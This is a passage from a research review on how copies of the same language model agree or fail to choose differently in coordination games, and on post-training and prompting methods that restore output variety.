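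Flint and colleagues chose pairs such as "White" and "African" because earlier research had found them sensitive to social bias, so these words are not neutral in the way that F and J are. The payoffs are the same for both words, but the words appear in very different contexts in a model's training data. Part of the preference for one word may therefore come from training, even when that preference appears only after several rounds.

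### Evidence about post-training

Most of these experiments tested only chat models, so they show how copies behave when there is no obvious answer, but not whether pretraining or post-training produced that behaviour. The supplement to *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), the preprint of the naming-game study, is a partial exception. It reports a test of the base version of Llama 3.1 70B in the game's opening interactions.

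The base model initially chose Q over M 52.5 percent of the time, so the researchers replaced the letters with random six-character strings and searched until they found a pair that the model chose between almost evenly. A strong bias toward one string still appeared by the second interaction. They conclude that collective bias cannot be attributed to fine-tuning.

The test shows that such a bias can exist without post-training. The base and chat models chose between different labels, so the results do not show whether post-training strengthens or weakens the bias. The test also covered only one model and one pair of strings, and it measured choices after preset histories, not the behaviour of whole groups.

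Post-training could matter more when copies play only once, because they have no history to use and need a strong habit to match each other's choices. Ansari's measurements show that tuning can turn a near-even choice into such a habit. In Llama 3.1, however, the chat model was slightly closer than the base model to an even split between Q and M.

Random strings would allow a more direct test, since neither the pretraining text nor the post-training examples are likely to contain them. Researchers could offer many pairs of these strings to every published checkpoint of an open model and record how uneven each checkpoint's first choices are. If post-training makes models more decisive in general, the choices should become more uneven. If it mainly strengthens preferences for familiar answers, the choices should stay about as uneven as in the base model.

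## When copies need to choose differently, and whether variety can be restored

Agreement is a disadvantage when copies have to split up, for example to search different parts of a building or fix different bugs in a program. The chance that two copies choose differently is 1 minus the agreement rate. A deterministic model, which always gives the same answer to the same prompt, therefore scores perfectly on tasks that reward matching and zero on tasks that reward differing.

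### Two ways to split up

*Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) illustrates the problem with the XOR game, in which two players each choose one of two actions and earn a point only if the actions differ. Players who share a deterministic policy always fail, and more training doesn't help, because any change to the policy changes both players' actions. The computer scientist Dana Angluin proved the general result in 1980, showing that identical processors in an anonymous network cannot take on different roles without randomness.

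Randomizing helps, but only up to a limit. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, calculate the highest possible probability that N copies choose N different options out of K when all of them draw from one distribution. The best distribution is an even one. The second copy then has to avoid one option, the third has to avoid two, and so on, which gives

(1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

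| Copies | Options | Best chance that all choose differently |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 2 | 10 | 90% |
| 5 | 5 | 4% |
| 5 | 100 | 90% |
| 10 | 10 | 0.04% |

Matching has no such limit, but it requires a narrow distribution instead of an even one. A model that does well at both matching and choosing differently therefore has to change its distribution when the instructions change.

Yuan and colleagues found that adjusting the temperature cannot solve this problem. In their task, two copies had to collect eight balls in at most ten steps without communicating. In the competitive version, a copy could take a ball only if the other had not selected it in the same step. In the cooperative version, both had to select the same ball. At temperature 0, the copies never completed the competitive version, because they revised their choices in the same way after each collision. Higher temperatures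 led them to choose different balls on some steps but also lowered their success in the cooperative version.

The other way for copies to choose differently is to use a difference between them. If one prompt says "Player 1" and the other says "Player 2", both copies can follow the rule that Player 1 takes the first option and Player 2 takes the second. Their choices will always differ if they both settle on this rule, so a strong tendency to agree becomes an advantage.

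A label that implies no division of the work is not enough to make copies choose differently. Yuan and colleagues called one copy the leader and the other the follower, and at temperature 0 the pair still completed no competitive episodes. Having each copy predict the other's choice helped more but was unreliable. A copy that expects its partner to take the red ball may switch to the blue one, but the partner can reason the same way and switch too. The copies' predictions were about 30 percent accurate in the competitive version and more than 90 percent accurate in the cooperative version, where the copies needed predictions less.

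The researchers next had each copy work out whether the task required sharing or dividing the targets, then take the part that fit its role. This raised the success rate across all versions of the task to 99.6 percent, compared with 71.1 percent for copies that predicted each other's moves.

### Self-play in matching and differing games

Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, had each of 13 models play a copy of itself in one-round games with two to ten actions. The copies played without communicating and were told that the other player was running the same model. Each copy received the payoff table and returned a probability for every action, and the researchers used these probabilities to calculate the expected joint payoff. They rotated the action labels so that a model could not appear to coordinate by always favouring the first one.

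A score of 0 means the copies did as well as in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium. The best joint outcome scores 1 and the worst scores −1. Several open models, including Gemma 3 12B, scored below −0.5 in games that reward differing but above 0 in games that reward matching. In a two-action game that rewards only differing, −0.5 would mean the copies matched three quarters of the time. The models could have scored about 0 just by stating equal probabilities. Poor random sampling can't explain this failure, because the scores used the probabilities the models stated.

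The two strongest models did not have this problem, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the games that reward differing. Copies that share a distribution cannot score that high, because with two actions they differ at most half the time and score about 0. Luna's copies must therefore have responded to some difference between their prompts. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the weaker models' failures to the lack of a player number that could break the tie, but they queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2. Luna probably used these roles and the weaker models didn't. If so, the gap between models reflects how well they use a role and is weak evidence of how varied their answers are.

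Model size did not predict success. The experiment included no base models, so it cannot show whether post-training made differing harder.

### The dining philosophers

The dining philosophers problem in computer science shows how identical programs can block each other when they act at the same time. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, each holds one fork and nobody can eat, which is called a deadlock.

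*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) gave each seat to a copy of the same model. At every step, each copy could grab the left or right fork, release its forks, or wait. The table shows how often the group deadlocked when all five acted at once without communicating.

| Player | Deadlocks |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 13% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% |
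| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |

Every model deadlocked more often than random players did, though each result comes from only 20 or 30 episodes, and the difference for GPT-5.2 could be due to chance. When the philosophers took turns, so that each could react to the last move, GPT-5.2, Llama and Gemini never deadlocked. Claude still deadlocked in 60 percent of episodes, mostly because its copies kept waiting until time ran out. The benchmark also counts these timeouts as deadlocks, so the deadlock rate does not directly measure agreement.

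The researchers then changed the instructions for Gemini, the model with the most deadlocks. In one version, even-numbered philosophers had to grab the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. In another, each philosopher had to wait a random turn or two before grabbing. Neither version produced a deadlock in 20 episodes, but the seat-number rule, which uses a real difference between the copies, produced 0.73 meals per step, compared with 0.28 for random waiting.

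Communication helped only when the copies had time to react to each other. With one round of messages before each move, Gemini's copies still deadlocked in 87 percent of episodes, but with three rounds they never did.

In a follow-up study, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), copies of Mistral-Small 24B earned an average reward of 0.827 without eating a single meal, because the reward included a bonus for avoiding deadlock. After being trained on this reward, Qwen3-14B produced fewer meals with five philosophers (0.008 per step, down from 0.020). Since the reward was flawed, this single run does not rule out using reinforcement learning to teach copies to split up.

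### Models that cannot choose at random

West and Potts found that chat models are bad at randomizing, and so did Ansari. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that GPT-4o answered 42 in 78 percent of 200 calls when asked for a uniformly random integer from 1 to 100. At that rate, two copies would pick the same number at least 61 percent of the time (0.78 squared), compared with 1 percent for truly random choices.

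When the prompt ruled out the model's favourite answer, the model mostly switched to another favourite. With 42 ruled out, it answered 37 in 52 percent of calls, so two copies would still match at least 27 percent of the time. The model also chose 7 in 97 percent of requests for a number from 1 to 10, and heads in 85 percent of coin flips.

This failure also undermines a standard solution to the XOR game. If players can communicate once, each can announce a random number, and the player with the higher number takes the first action. Patil and colleagues built this idea into small neural networks, which then succeeded every time, while networks without it did no better than chance. Software supplied the random numbers in that experiment, but if copies of GPT-4o made up their own numbers from 1 to 100, they would tie in most games.

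GPT-4o could state the correct probabilities for a random choice but did not follow them across separate calls. When told to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it answered A in all 200 calls. When it had to describe the distribution in a single answer, it correctly gave 70 and 30 percent. Step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem, because the random number the model generated during its reasoning was predictable.

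### Borrowing randomness from the prompt

Reasoning models sometimes find a source of variety in their prompts. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, studied groups of four copies that each decided whether to participate in an activity. The group did best when close to one third of its members participated. Each prompt included an identifier, a long random number with no stated purpose.

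GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash often treated the identifier as a random draw, and usually participated if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When each copy had its own identifier, this worked about as well as independent random choices. When all four copies shared an identifier, 91 percent of Sol groups were unanimous, compared with the 19 percent expected from independent choices. For Gemini, the figures were 88 and 22 percent.

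Copies with a shared identifier agreed because they applied the same rule to the same number. Identical prompts alone do not explain this agreement, since without any identifier 39 percent of Sol groups were unanimous, close to the 33 percent expected. Sol participated about a third of the time across many identifiers, so it had no fixed favourite. A model's answers can therefore look varied across prompts even though its copies nearly always agree on each one.

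Telling the copies to choose randomly and independently reduced this effect but did not remove it. With a shared identifier, 61 percent of Sol groups and 69 percent of Gemini groups were still unanimous, compared with 18 and 40 percent expected. Putting a private random number in each prompt did work. In all 768 answers, the models participated exactly when the number was below one third.

Some models do not use randomness even when it is available. In *Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (2026), each copy controlled one particle on a grid and tried to take a different role from its neighbours. To reach the best arrangement, a particle sometimes has to give up a role that is currently better than the alternatives. No model ever did this without a die to roll. When the models could roll a die and set its weights, Claude Opus 5.5 gave up such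 a role in 21 of 96 cases, and the other three models almost never did.

### Turning the tuning up and down

If narrowing makes copies agree, reversing it should make them agree less. The most direct test is to change the weights. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* calculates the difference between a tuned model's weights and its base model's, then adds between 0 and 125 percent of this difference to the base model. The prompt stayed the same throughout, so its format cannot explain the results, though it might in many comparisons of base and chat models.

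The models had to sample from simple distributions, such as a fair coin or an even choice among five options. As the researchers added more of the tuning, the models' choices moved further from the requested distribution. The probability of the most likely answer rose from 0.40 to 0.55 in OLMo 2, which had only the SFT update, and from 0.59 to 0.95 in Qwen2.5.

The study did not report how often copies agree, but these probabilities set limits on it. Copies of Qwen2.5 would match at most 59 percent of the time without the tuning and at least 90 percent of the time with it. For OLMo 2, the limits are at most 40 percent without the tuning and at least 30 percent with it. These ranges overlap, so we cannot conclude that agreement rose.

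The Qwen2.5 result is strong evidence that tuning causes default agreement on this kind of task. A control suggests that the content of the training matters, not just the amount. Qwen2.5-Coder was trained on trillions of additional tokens without instructions, and it matched the requested distributions slightly better than the original base model did. In OLMo 2, the error grew after every post-training stage, from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning.

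### Verbalized sampling

Prompting can also bring out variety without changing the weights. *Verbalized Sampling*, which traces narrowing to raters' typicality bias, proposes asking for several answers, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each, instead of a single answer. In creative writing, this made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from direct requests and recovered about two thirds of the base model's diversity. When models were asked to name US states, direct requests mostly produced a few, such as California and Texas, while the stated probabilities came close to how often each state appears in a large body of pretraining text.

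Asking for probabilities may not be necessary, though. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all possible answers. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, asking for probabilities raised coverage from 92.4 to 93.8 percent for a Llama 8B model and lowered it from 92.8 to 87.2 percent for GPT-4o.

Neither study measured agreement between copies. The effect on agreement would depend on how each copy's answer is chosen from its list. If two copies list the same five answers with equal probabilities, and software independently draws one answer for each copy, the answers match 20 percent of the time. If the copies choose for themselves, they may both favour the same answer.

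### Preference training that rewards rare answers

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, changed how preference pairs are chosen. Ordinary DPO usually trains a model to prefer the highest-scoring of several answers over the lowest-scoring one. Their method, DivPO, trains the model to prefer the rarest answer in a high-scoring group over the most common answer in a low-scoring group. The loss function is the same as in DPO, so any difference in the results comes from the choice of pairs.

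In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct invented people with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. After each kind of training, the researchers collected 10,000 outputs and divided the numbers of different names, cities and occupations by the number of valid outputs. The table gives the average of these three ratios. Some models trained on a fixed set of answers, and others on new answers generated during training.

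| Training | Fixed answers | New answers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17% | 17% |
| DPO | 20% | 9% |
| DivPO | 45% | 54% |

Ordinary DPO only rewarded valid outputs over invalid ones, so it did not directly favour any particular name. Even so, variety was much lower when the model trained on its own new answers. This fits the feedback loop described earlier for checkable rewards, where training reinforces whichever acceptable answers the model already gives most often.

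Counting different answers doesn't measure how often copies agree. A model that gives one name half the time and otherwise never repeats itself would score just over 50 percent on this measure, yet its copies would match at least 25 percent of the time. Lanchantin and colleagues did not report how often two outputs matched, but one of their examples gives some indication. They asked each model 16 times for five words that could appear in a story called "The Eyes of the World". The DPO model used "witness" 11 times, while the DivPO model's most common word, "omniscient", appeared 5 times. If no list repeated a word, two randomly chosen DPO lists would both contain "witness" 46 percent of the time, and two DivPO lists would both contain "omniscient" 8 percent of the time.

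The experiment shows that preference training does not have to narrow a model's outputs. It is weaker evidence about what caused the original narrowing, because rewarding rare answers could increase variety regardless of what had reduced it.

### Fine-tuning toward human variety

Of these remedies, only the fine-tuning in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* was tested by directly measuring the agreement rate. The researchers trained four small chat models on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a survey question. They then compared the probability that two runs of the model would give the same answer with the rate at which two people from that group did.

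Before this training, copies of three of the four models each matched their own model's other copies 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people matched each other on the median question. After about 3,000 training examples, the median was within 10 percent of the human level for every model on every survey. So SFT can lower agreement as well as raise it.

The paper also proves that a model close enough to the target distribution must have nearly the same agreement rate as the target. The two rates differ by at most the square root of the KL divergence from the target to the model, so a divergence of 0.01 allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points. The proof compares the model and the target on pairs of answers. The divergence for two independent answers is twice that for one, and a standard inequality limits how much the probability of any event, such as a match, can differ between two distributions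 with a given divergence.

Training on too little data can make copies agree more. Qwen3.5-2B's agreement started close to the human level, but early in training it rose to 2.2 times that level on one survey. One reason is that a small sample rarely has exactly the right proportions. Suppose people split evenly between two answers, but half of all training runs produce a model that answers 70 to 30 one way, and the other half produce the reverse. Averaged across runs, the models match the even split, but copies of any one model agree 58 percent of the time instead of 50.

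None of these remedies was tested on copies with a reward for matching. Copies of a model with human-like variety by default might still choose the same focal point when they have a reason to. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues before and after such training. The agreement rate should fall both with and without the reward if narrowing is the main cause of matching, but only without the reward if models mostly reason their way to a match.

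### Copies that work from different contexts

Copies with the same default answer can still choose differently if they receive different instructions and the model responds to them. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether post-training makes models less responsive to such instructions.

Researchers trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 on questions about everyday decisions. Each question had two reasonable answers, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism and collectivism, and the training favoured one side. When tested on new questions without further instructions, the models soon chose the trained side nearly every time, which the researchers call default collapse. With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when the prompt explicitly told them to. Both effects appeared with SFT, DPO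 and RLHF, and extended to topics that the training had left out.

This loss matters for copies with different contexts. Suppose one copy is told to put personal choice first and another is told to put the family's wishes first. The copies give opposite answers if the model follows both instructions, but both give the trained answer if it has lost this ability. Dierking and colleagues did not measure matches between copies, but their results imply that one-sided training can make copies agree even when their instructions should lead them to different answers.

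The damage was largely reversible. Most of the failures occurred on questions where the model could no longer identify which answer fitted the requested side. The researchers trained Llama-3.1 further to recognise the right answer, but not to follow the instruction. Its ability to follow either side rose from near zero to over 90 percent, while its default answers stayed mostly the same. Some of the improvement may have come from the similar wording of the two tasks, but the result still suggests that copies can share a narrow default and choose differently when their contexts differ.

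The training was deliberately one-sided, so it does not show how much ordinary post-training weakens a model's response to context. GPT-4.1 mini was already a finished chat model before the experiment and could follow either side well, so its ordinary post-training had evidently not removed this ability.

Differences in context can also make a group of copies look more varied than the model is. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* reports that, on survey questions, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57 percent of the combinations of persona and question. Varying the order of the options and the wording of the question brought its overall answers closer to those of real respondents, reducing the error by 21 percent. Much of the variety came from the changing prompts, so it would disappear among copies given the same prompt.

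The same problem affects a remedy that Dierking and colleagues propose for default collapse. Their method lets developers set how often each side should appear in a model's answers, and in a first test it moved the proportions closer to the target. But it measures those proportions across many prompts, so a model could meet a 50 percent target by always taking one side on half of the prompts and the other side on the rest. Two copies given the same prompt would still agree every time.
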